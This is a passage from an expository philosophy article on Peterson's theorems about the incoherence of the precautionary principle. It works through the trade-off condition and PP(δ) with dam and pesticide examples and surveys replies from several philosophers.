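The second clause is also hard to believe even when there is only one possible catastrophe. Suppose two dams each have a 10% chance of collapse, and one powers a million homes while the other powers ten. Under PP(α) the two are equally good. The idea of precaution doesn't require this. Stewart says in a footnote that an advocate may want to appeal to other considerations in such cases. So the first theorem refutes a version of precaution that hardly anyone would want to defend, and a small change to that version avoids the refutation.

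The repair does not help against Peterson's other theorem. When each act has one catastrophic outcome and these outcomes are equally bad, the first clause of PP(α) implies PP(δ), because a rule that applies to every difference in likelihood also applies to the large ones.

### The second theorem

In the second theorem, PP(δ) replaces PP(α) and the trade-off condition replaces covariance. Peterson shows that PP(δ), the trade-off condition, dominance and total order are jointly inconsistent. The following short proof is close to Stewart's.

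1. Take an act Y with one catastrophic outcome, and make its ordinary prospects worse. By the trade-off condition, some nonnegligible reduction in the likelihood of catastrophe makes up for this exactly. Call the resulting act X. Then X ∼ Y.
2. The catastrophe is the same outcome under both acts, so it is equally bad. If it was likely enough under Y, it is still not negligibly unlikely under X. This meets the first two provisos of PP(δ).
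3. Suppose the reduction was large enough to count as a "sufficient" difference. This meets the third proviso, so by PP(δ), X ≻ Y.
4. X ∼ Y and X ≻ Y contradict each other.

Suppose a government in a poor region wants to build a dam for electricity. A higher dam is more likely to make the region prosperous but also more likely to collapse and flood the towns below it. The numbers in brackets are utilities.

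| | Very prosperous (200) | Prosperous (100) | Poor (0) | Dam collapses (−900) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dam | 0% | 40% | 58% | 2% | 22 |
| Medium dam | 0% | 85% | 8% | 7% | 22 |
| High dam | 42% | 46% | 0% | 12% | 22 |

Choosing the low dam instead of the medium one lowers the chance of prosperity from 85% to 40% and the chance of collapse from 7% to 2%. With the planner's utilities, these changes cancel out exactly, so the planner is indifferent between the two dams. The trade-off condition requires that such indifference be possible. But if 2% is more than negligible and a difference of five percentage points is sufficient, the low dam is strictly better under PP(δ), which contradicts the planner's indifference.

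Like the proof of the first theorem, this proof uses neither dominance nor total order. Boyer-Kassem had suggested in 2017 that PP(δ) and the trade-off condition conflict directly, and Stewart's generalized theorem confirms this. Stewart's trade-off condition requires only that, for one pair of acts, choosing the more dangerous act is acceptable. The two acts need not be equally good.

### Why the size of the trade-off matters

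The proof depends heavily on step 3. The trade-off condition guarantees a "nonnegligible" change in the likelihood of catastrophe, while PP(δ) applies only if the change is "sufficient". If a change can be nonnegligible without being sufficient, step 3 fails, and the two conditions can both hold.

Suppose the government counts only differences of ten points or more as sufficient. The low and medium dams differ by five points, so PP(δ) does not rank them, and the planner may treat them as equally good.

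Stewart closes the gap by requiring, in his version of the trade-off condition, that the more dangerous act be *sufficiently* more likely to lead to catastrophe, in the same sense of "sufficiently" as in PP(δ). Stefánsson's formal framework defines nonnegligible and sufficient differences in likelihood separately. A nonnegligible difference is at least as large as the difference between an impossible event and a reference event that is just likely enough not to be negligible. A sufficient difference is at least as large as the difference between that reference event and another one that is "sufficiently" more likely. These definitions don't require a nonnegligible difference to be as large as a sufficient one.

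Several small trade-offs can also close the gap. The high dam in the table has a 12% chance of collapse, five percentage points more than the medium dam, and its better economic prospects exactly offset the added risk. The low dam is then exactly as good as the medium dam, and the medium dam is exactly as good as the high dam, so by transitivity the low dam is exactly as good as the high dam. But the chances of collapse for the low and high dams differ by ten points, which the government counts as sufficient, so PP(δ) again leads to a contradiction by making the low dam strictly better.

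This version of the argument does require transitivity. A planner could rank two dams by their chance of collapse when those chances differ by at least ten points, and by expected utility otherwise. She would satisfy PP(δ), completeness and dominance, and would accept five-point trade-offs. She would violate only transitivity, because she would rank the low dam equal to the medium dam, the medium dam equal to the high dam, and the low dam above the high dam. Stefánsson later used chains of this kind to prove a stronger theorem.

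A chain also has to be long enough to reach a sufficient difference, and it may not be. The high dam can make up for its extra risk only because it might make the region *very* prosperous. If no ordinary outcome were better than "prosperous", how much extra risk of collapse could better ordinary prospects offset?

Let ordinary utilities run from 0 to R, and let the catastrophe have a utility of −L. The most favourable case for a trade-off starts with an act whose ordinary outcomes are all as bad as possible and ends with one whose ordinary outcomes are all as good as possible. If the chance of catastrophe is c at the start and c + e at the end, the two expected utilities are equal when

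−cL = (1 − c − e)R − (c + e)L,

which gives

e = (1 − c) · R / (R + L).

With R = 100 and L = 900, e is always below ten percentage points if c is above zero, so no trade-off or chain of trade-offs can offset a difference of ten points. If "sufficient" means ten points or more, a planner who maximizes expected utility with these numbers therefore satisfies PP(δ). She also satisfies dominance, completeness, transitivity and covariance, and still accepts the five-point trade-off between the low and medium dams. If she thinks a collapse is much worse, with L = 9,900, the limit falls to one point.

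So PP(δ) is compatible with every other condition if some nonnegligible trade-offs are acceptable but ordinary goods can never offset a large enough difference in risk. Peterson's theorem applies only if the trade-offs are large enough, or if people can keep making them without the steps shrinking so quickly that their total stays limited. For example, offsets of one point, half a point, a quarter of a point and so on never add up to more than two points.

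This also explains why Peterson could not use von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition against PP(δ). Continuity requires people to accept some chance of catastrophe, but that chance may be as small as one in a trillion. People may ignore chances of that size under PP(δ), so it does not conflict with continuity. Peterson therefore needed a stronger condition on trade-offs to refute PP(δ), although continuity was enough to refute strict caution.

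Stefánsson identifies a related, unstated assumption in Peterson's argument. For any act that might lead to a catastrophe, unless the catastrophe is already almost certain, some other logically possible act is sufficiently more likely to lead to it. For example, using more of a dangerous chemical might lead to disaster in more states of the world. He thinks this assumption is harmless, because PP(δ) would never apply if nobody could ever raise the likelihood of catastrophe sufficiently. That seems right, but the existence of a sufficiently more dangerous act does not guarantee that ordinary goods could make up for the danger, as the dam example with a limit on prosperity shows.

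### Can an advocate of precaution reject PP(δ)?

Peterson wrote that PP(δ) is presumably "so weak that it cannot reasonably be refuted by any advocate" of the precautionary principle. Some evidence supports this. According to Stefánsson, Steel, one of the principle's most careful defenders, accepts that his own version implies PP(δ). Steel's answer to Peterson is to reject the trade-off condition. The provisos also remove most of what makes PP(α) look fanatical.

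Even so, PP(δ) is stronger than it looks, because it has no "other things being equal" clause. Once the three provisos hold, the less dangerous act is better however the two acts differ otherwise. If, barring a collapse, the low dam would certainly leave the region in poverty and the medium dam would make everyone rich, PP(δ) still favours the low dam. A weaker principle would favour the act less likely to lead to catastrophe only when the two acts had otherwise similar prospects. That principle is compatible with trade-offs, and expected utility satisfies it, as would almost any sensible rule. The theorem depends on the further claim that a sufficient difference in danger overrides everything else.

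Some advocates of the precautionary principle can reasonably deny that further claim. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration commits its followers only to "cost-effective" measures, and they may think that condemning a region to poverty to avoid five points of risk is not cost-effective. Stefánsson declines to guess whether the Declaration's signatories would have accepted PP(δ). Those who follow Hansson in formalizing precaution as maximin must reject PP(δ), because maximin ranks all three dams equally, just as it ranks the two reactors equally.

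Stefánsson also uses a threshold version of precaution to challenge Peterson's claim. Under this version, if two acts risk equally bad catastrophes, an act whose likelihood of catastrophe is at or below a fixed level is better than one whose likelihood is above it. If the level is 1%, the likelihoods for the low and medium dams are both above it, so the threshold version does not rank them, and an advocate may choose the medium dam in violation of PP(δ). Conversely, if one act's likelihood is just below the level and another's is just above it, the threshold version ranks them, but the difference may be too small for PP(δ) to apply. Neither version implies the other, and Stefánsson concludes that Peterson's claim was unwarranted.

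Boyer-Kassem reads PP(δ) as comparing only the most likely catastrophe of each act. He objects that it can therefore favour the act that is more dangerous overall.

Peterson's claim therefore does not hold for every advocate of precaution. His theorem is a problem for those who agree with Steel that a large enough difference in the danger of catastrophe should settle a choice by itself. This is still an important group, because it includes most people who want precaution to be an alternative to cost-benefit analysis and not just a reminder to take large losses seriously.

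### What "incoherent" means in Peterson's title

Sunstein's strong version of the principle contradicts itself by forbidding every option, but PP(δ) does not, despite the paper's title. PP(δ) favours one act over another only if the other is sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe, and two acts cannot each be more likely to do so than the other. "Incoherent" in the title means that PP(δ) is inconsistent with a particular set of further conditions. Someone who gives up the trade-off condition can keep PP(δ) and all the rest, because the rule that ranks acts by their total probability of catastrophe, and breaks ties by expected utility, satisfies PP(δ), dominance, total order and covariance.

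Peterson wrote in 2007 that at least one of the four conditions must be given up. He argued that it should be precaution, because dominance, the trade-off condition and total order are all "fundamental" principles of rational decision-making. In the same year, he used the theorem in *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* to advise doctors against precaution as a decision rule. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, he has also described the result more boldly, as showing that people cannot reasonably use the principle in any form when a decision might prove fatal. Some philosophers have agreed with him, including Jan Sprenger, who wrote in 2012 that Peterson had "convincingly" shown the conflict between precaution and attractive principles of rational choice (quoted by Stewart).

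Decision theorists have defended two of the three conditions, dominance and transitivity, for decades. The third, the trade-off condition, first appeared in Peterson's 2006 paper, as Boyer-Kassem points out, and the proof relies on it most heavily. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, concludes that the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. A person who accepts precaution can reject the trade-off condition without contradicting herself. He also quotes Peterson's concession that the key intuition behind the condition "is at odds with the precautionary principle".

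The theorem still matters because many people who favour precaution accept trade-offs with catastrophic risks in practice, and if they also accept PP(δ), they cannot accept trade-offs of every size. The question is how large a trade-off people actually accept.

Peterson's own example is medical research. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers at a London hospital became critically ill after receiving TGN1412, an experimental antibody. He argues that clinical trials must continue despite such accidents because their benefits outweigh the risks, and that a precautionary rule would prohibit most trials. This is a good objection to a crude rule against any activity that might be dangerous. But PP(δ) does not prohibit the trials, because cancelling a trial removes its risk entirely and PP(δ) does not compare acts with no risk of catastrophe to acts with some. An advocate could also deny that six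 severe illnesses are a catastrophe in the relevant sense.

Stefánsson gave an example in 2018 that involves a larger danger. He wrote that most people happily endorse research on artificial intelligence for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses, even though they know that many scholars have warned of catastrophic and even existential risks from it. He thinks the research plausibly raises the likelihood of catastrophe by a nonnegligible amount. If he is right, people do accept trade-offs of the kind Peterson described. But the increase may be too small to count as "sufficient" under PP(δ), and an advocate of the principle who thought it was large enough could answer that people should not have endorsed the research.

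## Replies that precaution is not a decision rule, from 2006 onward

Peterson wrote in 2007 that there is "nothing wrong with the precautionary principle" as long as nobody uses it for decision-making. Several philosophers take a similar view. They do not dispute the proof, but they deny that it applies to the principle, because they think the principle was never a rule for ranking acts. Depending on the account, it guides beliefs, how officials set up a problem, which decision rule they choose, or which arguments they accept in public debate.

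These accounts must still affect what people do, or they would have little point. Peterson's second theorem covers any method that produces a ranking of acts, however people arrive at it. If sizeable trade-offs are possible, the method must give up PP(δ), the trade-off condition, or both. A defender who gives up PP(δ), and so denies that a sufficient difference in the likelihood of catastrophe settles a choice, does not disagree with Peterson. A defender who keeps something as strong as PP(δ) still faces the conflict when choosing between acts.

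### Precaution as a guide to belief

Peterson's main example is again the 2006 drug trial in London, in which doctors gave TGN1412 to all six volunteers at almost the same time. Peterson argues that it was reasonable to expect an inflammatory overreaction, and that anyone who expected one would have staggered the doses. A more cautious belief would have led to a safer trial, without any special decision rule.

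He defends the general principle that risk assessors should prefer false positives to false negatives. Scientists usually have the opposite preference, because they build on earlier findings and one false belief leads to more. But a risk assessment is supposed to protect people, and wrongly believing that a substance is safe may be disastrous, whereas a false alarm seldom is.

Peterson rejects the further claim that the burden of proof should fall on whoever says a substance is safe. He argues that many people already believe genetically modified food is safe, and that they shouldn't have to change their minds without being given a reason. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same article, where he says that if the precautionary principle is read as a guide to belief, it is rational to believe a new substance is dangerous until sound science shows it to be safe. Perhaps he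 means this default to apply only to substances nobody has a view about yet.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Harris and Søren Holm object to a related proposal that gives more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety. They think such a policy would gradually distort people's picture of the world and eventually do more harm than good. Stephen John replies that regulators and researchers have different aims and may use different standards. Peterson's proposal applies only to decision makers, so it avoids the most serious part of Harris and Holm's objection.

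### What happens at the point of choice

With the earlier utilities for the pesticide (1 for better crops, 0 for a ban and −9,999 if people die), spraying has an expected utility of 1 − 10,000p, where p is the probability that the pesticide is poisonous. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any probability from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000. An official who uses the lower figure calculates 0.8 and approves the pesticide, while one who prefers false positives to false negatives uses the higher figure, calculates −1, and bans it.

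So the cautious belief changes the official's decision, but the conflict does not return, because she still maximizes expected utility. If better crops were worth 3 instead of 1, approving the pesticide would have an expected utility of about 1, and she would approve it. She lets large enough gains outweigh a risk of catastrophe, and she gives up PP(δ) wherever it is incompatible with doing so.

The result is different if beliefs are all-or-nothing and the official refuses to do what she believes is dangerous. Suppose she believes a dam is dangerous unless its chance of collapse is below 5%, and she always prefers a dam she believes is safe to one she believes is dangerous. Otherwise she goes by expected utility. The medium dam has a 7% chance of collapse, an 85% chance of making the region prosperous, and an expected utility of 22. Now suppose its chance of bringing prosperity falls to 40%,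 making poverty more likely. How much would its chance of collapse have to fall to make up for this?

If the new dam's chance of collapse is c, its expected utility is 40 − 900c. When c is between 5% and 7%, this is −5 or lower, so the new dam is worse than the medium dam. Once c falls below 5%, she believes that the new dam is safe and strictly prefers it, although its expected utility is still only about −5. The new dam goes from worse to better without ever being exactly as good, which violates the trade-off condition. "Do not build what you believe to be dangerous" is a decision rule, and it still conflicts with that condition when the precaution is built into what counts as dangerous.

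Much therefore depends on whether the standard of evidence changes with the benefits. Juzaszek (2025), in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, quotes a proposal by John that it should. On this proposal, the evidence that policymakers demand before accepting a claim varies with the expected costs of wrongly accepting it and wrongly failing to accept it. For the pesticide, a mistaken ban costs 1 and a mistaken approval costs 9,999. The expected costs are equal when

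p × 9,999 = (1 − p) × 1,

which gives p = 1 in 10,000. This is exactly the probability at which the two options have equal expected utility. An official who sets her standard in this way and bans whatever she believes to be poisonous avoids the conflict, but she is also no more cautious than ordinary expected utility.

The official who picked the higher probability is more cautious than that, but she may be counting the deaths twice. The utility of −9,999 already reflects how bad they would be. If she also leans towards the higher probability for that reason, she counts them again in the probabilities.

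One way to avoid this is Peterson's ecumenical principle, that a precautionary appraisal should consider all expert views, not just the most prominent. He adds that it is permissible to believe a claim if at least some experts believe it. Lee Elkin, in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, objects that an official could then side with the most influential experts and ignore the rest, which the principle was supposed to prevent. Elkin would have the official adopt all the experts' probabilities as a set. Averaging them would hide the disagreement, since credences of 0.3 and 0.9 would become 0.6.

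An act must still be chosen, and Elkin suggests two rules for this without defending either at length. The first is to choose the act with the highest minimum expected utility. If one expert's probability for the pesticide is 1 in 50,000 and another's is 1 in 5,000, the minimum expected utility of spraying is −1, so the official bans it. If better crops were worth 3, she would approve it. This rule allows trade-offs without requiring anyone to adjust their beliefs. The second rule, as Elkin states it, permits an act only if it is best by every expert's probabilities. In the original example it permits neither option, because the experts disagree about which is best.

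### Two puzzles about evidence

Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, raise two puzzles about how much evidence precaution should require. They direct the puzzles at the principle as a decision rule, under which enough evidence of severe enough damage triggers a remedy. But the puzzles are also a problem for the belief reading, since anyone who prefers false positives must decide how much evidence of safety is enough.

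One puzzle is whether the standard of evidence should depend on how severe the damage would be. If it should not, then the evidence needed to act against an experimental reactor is the same whether a meltdown would kill ten people or ten billion, which is absurd. If it should, someone has to judge the severity, and interested parties disagree. An environmental regulator may think the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species is severe, while a construction company does not. If one party's judgment that the damage is severe is enough, the standard will be too low in almost every case. Carter and Peterson argue that if all interests count equally, the average judgment of severity will hardly vary from case to case, because developers always play the damage down and regulators always play it up.

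Steglich-Petersen (2015), in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, answers that every decision rule used in public policy requires someone to weigh competing interests, and that the political process exists to do this. Carter and Peterson reply that the difficulty they raised concerns how to formulate the principle, not just how to apply it, and that a democratic process would come close to the equal weighting they had already rejected.

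Steglich-Petersen seems to have the stronger argument. The average stays fixed only if the parties' ratings barely change with the size of the damage. That might be true of salmon, but a developer and a regulator would both rate ten billion deaths as far worse than ten. Juzaszek also leaves the weighing to politics, and accepts that political stakes can raise or lower the amount of evidence lawmakers need. That makes the belief reading workable, but it also means that the reading does not consistently favour caution.

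The other puzzle concerns the de minimis threshold. Suppose you estimate that a substance has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing cancer, but you are only 1% sure that the estimate is right. Multiplying the two numbers gives one in a hundred billion, so the less you trust the estimate, the smaller the risk appears. Multiplying 1% by the probability that the substance is safe gives the more sensible result that safety is very uncertain, but Carter and Peterson see no principled reason to prefer this calculation. Using separate thresholds for the risk and for confidence in the estimate doesn't help, because a much smaller risk could then fail the test only because confidence was slightly too low.

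Steglich-Petersen's reason for calculating the probability of safety is that many versions of the principle, including the Wingspread statement, require the proponent of an activity to show that it is safe. Carter and Peterson answer that the burden of proof determines who must supply the information and not how to combine it. They are right about that. But both calculations leave something out, namely the chance of cancer if the estimate is wrong. Call it q. The overall chance of cancer is then

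0.01 × (1 in a billion) + 0.99 × q.

The calculation that makes the risk tiny sets q to 0, and the one that makes safety doubtful sets q to 1. Neither value is reasonable. If q is 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is also about 1 in 1,000, which is far from negligible.

Carter and Peterson themselves nearly supply this missing term. Steglich-Petersen had pointed out that doubts about whether a weather forecast is for the right city do not by themselves make a storm more likely. They agree, but say that precaution is different because most risks that reach public debate are not de minimis, which is a claim about q. The puzzle remains serious only where nobody can say anything about q, but many people want the principle for those cases.

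### Setting up the problem and choosing a rule

In her 2006 paper *The precautionary principle: a new approach to public decision-making?*, Katie Steele applies precaution to how officials set up a decision problem, before they use a rule to choose an act. Peterson's theorems take the table of acts, states and outcomes as given, so a principle about what belongs in the table need not conflict with them.

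For example, suppose the probability that the pesticide is poisonous is 1 in 50,000, so that spraying has an expected utility of 0.8 and a ban has 0. Someone then proposes a one-season trial. If the pesticide is harmless, the delay reduces the value of better crops from 1 to 0.9. If it is poisonous, the trial reveals this before anyone dies, and the government bans it. The trial has an expected utility of almost 0.9, so it is now the best option. The Wingspread demand to examine "the full range of alternatives" can change the best option in this way while the official still maximizes expected utility. But if the set-up rule instead removed every act with more than a 5% chance of catastrophe whenever a safer one was available, it would have the same effect as the rule against building dangerous dams, and the conflict would return.

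Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats precaution partly as a restriction on which decision rules people may use. Under his Meta-Precautionary Principle, officials should not let scientific doubt stop them from acting against grave dangers to the environment. This excludes rules that can block action when the science is uncertain, such as a form of cost-benefit analysis that requires firm probabilities, but it does not determine whether the limit for arsenic in drinking water should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. It permits both maximin and expected utility with rough personal probabilities. Taken alone, then, the Meta-Precautionary Principle is compatible with all of Peterson's other conditions.

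Steel combines it with adjustable conditions on knowledge and harm, and with a requirement that the precaution be proportional to the threat. Proportionality means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it, and that officials should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. The first part is Steel's answer to Sunstein. He argues that a de minimis threshold would not be enough, because a precaution's own side effects may also be likely enough to exceed it.

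Once these parts select precautions, the theorem applies to the whole account, so Steel also has to reject the trade-off condition.

### Reasonable measures and mid-level principles

The bioethicist David Resnik defends a looser principle, that people should take reasonable measures against serious and plausible threats. In *The precautionary principle and medical decision making* (2004), the factors that determine whether a response is reasonable include the balance of benefit and harm, realism, proportionality and consistency. Resnik presents this principle as an alternative to expected utility for doctors and patients. In 2021 he dismissed Peterson's critique as a proof against a straw man.

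PP(δ) is a straw man of Resnik's own principle. It favours the less dangerous act however much people lose by choosing it, whereas Resnik requires them to consider that loss. A planner who follows him could choose the medium dam over the low one on the grounds that ending poverty justifies five more points of risk. But PP(δ) is not a straw man of every version of the precautionary principle, since Steel's version implies it.

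Resnik's principle is open to Peterson's other complaint. Peterson argued in 2007 that precaution is either an unreasonable decision rule or "normatively empty", with no implications for what anyone should do. He wanted a formulation that yields an answer for every input of qualitative information. That is a lot to ask, since courts apply standards of reasonable care without an algorithm and few people think those standards are empty. Still, two people who follow Resnik could choose different dams and each claim to be acting with precaution.

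In 2019 Per Sandin and Peterson asked whether precaution is a mid-level moral principle, one that falls between general ethical theories and judgements about particular cases. In medical ethics, for example, two such principles are that doctors should respect patients' choices and avoid harming them. A mid-level principle gives a reason for acting, which other principles can outweigh. On this reading, the low dam's lower risk is a reason to choose it, and the region's poverty is a reason to choose the medium dam. Precaution affects the choice without always deciding it, so PP(δ) does not follow. The conflict would return only if someone gave precaution priority over every other principle.

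### Precaution as a political principle

Some philosophers base precaution on a moral duty not to impose risks on people without their consent. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, argue that this duty cannot be the rule for public decisions. Road traffic endangers people who never agreed to the risk, yet societies allow it because making it completely safe would cost too much. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar therefore propose a political principle that balances the duty against a community's other goals and values.

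To make this usable, they offer an argument scheme as a starting point for public debate. An appeal to precaution against a technology has to establish five premises:

- The technology aims at some benefit and can produce it.
- It is scientifically plausible that the technology leads to a certain harm.
- The harm is significant.
- There is no morally acceptable scenario in which the potential victims would give informed consent to the risk.
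- If the harm happened, the benefit would not compensate for it.

If all five hold, the community must use an alternative that does not impose such a risk. If there is none, it must mitigate the harm, and if it cannot, it must ban the technology until there is new evidence.

Their example is a 2001 dispute in which Ireland asked an international tribunal to act against British plants that would release nuclear waste into the Irish Sea. The judges disagreed about which country had to prove its case. Under the scheme, the central question would have been whether it was scientifically plausible that the waste would harm living things.

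Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar say that the scheme avoids incoherence because a valid scheme cannot lead from true premises to contradictory conclusions. At best this answers Sunstein's objection, since a valid scheme can still conflict with Peterson's other conditions.

How does the scheme deal with the dams? Suppose the people downstream would never consent to a risk of being flooded, prosperity would not compensate for a flood, and the region has no alternative and no way to mitigate the harm. The scheme then bans all three dams. It would also ban a dam with a tenth of the low dam's risk, because none of the premises mentions how likely the harm is beyond its being plausible. This is stricter than PP(δ), and it rules out the compromises between risk and ordinary goods that motivate the trade-off condition. (The scheme determines which acts are acceptable and does not rank them, so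 Peterson's proof does not apply to it directly, though Stewart's later theorems cover rules of this kind.)

People might well accept a 2% chance of a flood in return for a good chance of escaping poverty. The premise about consent would then be false, and the scheme would not ban the low dam. So a community can make trade-offs under the scheme, but only those that the potential victims might accept.

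### A precautionary slippery slope

A slippery slope argument opposes a step, even if the step is acceptable in itself, because it is likely to lead through further steps to something much worse. Fumagalli (2025), in *A novel type of precautionary argument for situations of severe uncertainty*, defends a precautionary form of this argument and identifies the main factors that determine its strength.

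An argument of this kind could be made against the medium dam, because a planner who accepts five more points of risk for it has the same reason to accept another five for the high dam. If she treats the argument as one consideration among others, a large enough gain can outweigh it, and there is no conflict with the trade-off condition. If she treats it as decisive whenever the slope ends in catastrophe, she has to refuse the medium dam however prosperous it would make the region, and Peterson's theorem again applies to her rule.

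## Replies that reject one of Peterson's conditions, 2014 to 2017

Steel and Boyer-Kassem both treat precaution as a rule for choosing between acts, so Peterson's theorem applies to it. They accept that the proof is valid but dispute its premises. In his 2014 book, Steel rejects the trade-off condition because it requires more precision than planners facing scientific uncertainty usually have. In a 2017 exchange in *Risk Analysis*, which had published the theorem, Boyer-Kassem raised three objections, Peterson answered them, and Boyer-Kassem replied.

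### Exact offsets and coarse categories

Under the trade-off condition, if an act's ordinary prospects get worse, some reduction in the likelihood of catastrophe makes up for this *precisely*. Stefánsson quotes Steel's objection to that word. Steel imagines a planner who can sort outcomes only into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and the evidence for them only into grades such as strong, minimal and merely possible. Suppose an excellent outcome becomes more credible relative to a good one. Steel thinks it would be arbitrary to specify how much more credible catastrophe would have to become, relative to a poor outcome, to cancel that advantage exactly. The planner does not know whether an excellent outcome is two or three times as good as a good one, or how much worse a catastrophic outcome is than a poor one.

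The example with four possible gains, which Boyer-Kassem uses to illustrate the trade-off condition, shows how much depends on such numbers.

| | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chances | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Modified chances | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% | 0 |

The loss of 0.5 from the two better outcomes and the gain of 0.5 from the two worse ones cancel out. (If the gains are in dollars, someone who dislikes risk will still prefer the second row, because its gains are less spread out.)

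The exact offset depends on the size of the gap between the worst outcome and −5, even if the order of the outcomes stays the same. If the worst outcome is −100, shifting about half a percentage point of probability from it to −5 makes up for the loss. If it is −6, shifting all 25 points gains only 0.25, so no reduction in its likelihood is enough. Calling the worst outcome "catastrophic" suggests a large gap but doesn't specify its size.

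Coarse categories are enough for some decisions. According to Neil Manson's review of Steel's book, Steel classes the possible effects of climate change as catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. Steel denies that a carbon tax would be an economic catastrophe, since its estimated cost is 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. Someone who accepts both judgements can favour the tax without calculating any offset. But the categories do not help her choose between a moderate tax and a steep one if both leave some chance of catastrophe.

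Boyer-Kassem suggests on Peterson's behalf that the proof requires only that acts which offset each other exactly exist in principle, and the planner need not be able to identify them. With more information she could judge likelihoods more finely, and with more thought about her values she could judge more finely how bad the outcomes are. Steel would have to argue that such refinements make no sense even in theory. Boyer-Kassem thinks this may be true in some cases but is false in many interesting ones.

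This answer does not fully defend the trade-off condition either, because precision and willingness to trade are separate matters. A planner with exact probabilities and utilities can still rank dams by their chance of collapse and use expected utility only to break ties, so that no amount of prosperity offsets a higher chance of collapse. Conversely, a planner with coarse categories may be confident that the medium dam is at least as good as the low one without knowing whether they are equally good. If the difference in danger between them is "sufficient", that judgement contradicts PP(δ), which makes the low dam strictly better. Stefánsson later proved a theorem from a condition weakened to require only "at least as good".

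Steel's objection works against the condition as Peterson worded it, but not if "precisely" is replaced with "at least". Steel would find it awkward to reject this weaker wording, because he writes that defenders of precaution often dismiss absolutist readings as "unfair distortions". Anyone who is not an absolutist accepts some extra danger for some gain, however roughly she measures the two. She can still keep PP(δ) if the extra danger she accepts is always too small to count as sufficient, but then her defence depends on how small the trade-offs are, not on how roughly she measures them.

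### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Peterson takes the table of acts, states and outcomes as given. Boyer-Kassem objects that this excludes many cases in which people want precaution. Dominance, the trade-off condition and PP(δ) all compare outcomes, so applying them requires a list of each act's possible outcomes. Stirling and Gee cite damage to the ozone layer and the link between "mad cow disease" and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in people as dangers that were missing from the list.

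The risk researcher Terje Aven instead thinks precaution applies when scientists have no accurate model for predicting an act's consequences, for example when they disagree about what an oil spill would do to fish. According to Boyer-Kassem, Aven also holds that a lack of probabilities is not enough to trigger the principle. If Aven is right, Peterson has shown only that precaution is incoherent in cases where it does not apply.

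In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) maintains that he can answer every objection. He replies to this one, in a passage that Boyer-Kassem quotes, that the theorem makes no assumption "whatsoever about what the decisionmaker knows". It assumes only that the outcomes have some order of likelihood and some order of desirability, which she might discover if she received more information. Boyer-Kassem accepts this for likelihood but not for desirability, because some outcomes may remain incomparable however much anyone learns about them. That is a different objection from the one Peterson answered, and Boyer-Kassem's rejoinder ends by claiming success only on the other two.

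Peterson's reply defends the theorem's logic, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to decide. There may be a fact about how a fully informed person would have ranked chlorofluorocarbons against other refrigerants. But an official who had to decide whether to approve them before anyone suspected they harmed the ozone layer could not have used that ranking, and so could not have followed or violated PP(δ) on purpose.

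Adding an outcome called "some catastrophe nobody has thought of" would not lead to a contradiction in most cases. Stefánsson's planner does something similar when she judges that solar geoengineering makes unforeseen harm more likely. PP(δ) ranks two acts only if their catastrophes are equally bad, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge that an unknown catastrophe is exactly as bad as a known one. Without that judgement, PP(δ) would not rank the acts.

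This objection therefore narrows the theorem's scope but does not refute it within that scope. Stefánsson agrees that the framework does not model people who know their list is incomplete, but points out that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule for them, cautious or otherwise. Stewart doubts that precaution has any interesting application without some description of the outcomes. He adds that the description can be vague and provisional, since the mathematics requires nothing more.

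An advocate could still restrict the principle to dangers that nobody has identified. But it would then not apply to most disputes over precaution, including those about climate change and nuclear power, because somebody has already named the catastrophe they fear. Steel does not accept the restriction, and he applies the principle even in some cases where the probabilities are known.

### Catastrophes and ordinary goods on one scale

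Peterson called Boyer-Kassem's objection about commensurability "arguably his most important concern". Two goods are commensurable if people can value them on a common scale. Steel's definition requires some unit of value, such as a dollar, in which a person could name an amount exactly equal in value to each good.

Boyer-Kassem argues that the trade-off condition assumes a common scale for catastrophic and ordinary outcomes, and that the precautionary principle is incompatible with such a scale. He quotes Peterson's own description of the idea behind the principle, that people ought to avoid some outcomes "even if the potential benefit of accepting such a risk is enormous". Anyone who accepts this idea already denies that ordinary benefits can make up for the risk. Boyer-Kassem concludes that PP(δ) and the trade-off condition express opposite views, so it is unsurprising that they lead to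 a contradiction.

Boyer-Kassem also objects more generally to putting outcomes on a common scale. Suppose a dam would bring cheap power to a city but might drown people in the villages below it. He worries that it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against lives lost in another. Risk analysts often avoid doing so by reporting each effect in its own units, such as the number of deaths. This concern does not depend on any line between catastrophes and lesser harms, so it would apply even to a dam that might drown one person.

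"Incommensurable" can mean two things here, and only one of them supports precaution. If deaths and prosperity are *incomparable*, there may be no fact about whether the low dam or the medium dam is better. The trade-off condition is then false of the two dams. But if they differ sufficiently in danger, PP(δ) is false of them too, because it implies that the low dam is strictly better. Incommensurability supports PP(δ) only if it means that avoiding catastrophe has *priority*, so that a sufficient difference in danger outweighs any difference in prosperity.

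Stefánsson thinks Boyer-Kassem has something like priority in mind, and doubts that it follows from Peterson's description, since a person might refuse an enormous benefit but accept a gigantic one. The weaker meaning allows some trade-offs. Stefánsson imagines scoring the freedom and the pleasure in a person's life from 1 to 10. There may be no answer to whether a life with 6 units of freedom and 4 of pleasure is better than one with 4 of freedom and 6 of pleasure. But a life with 2 of freedom and 10 of pleasure may be at least as good as one with 3 of freedom and 2 of pleasure.

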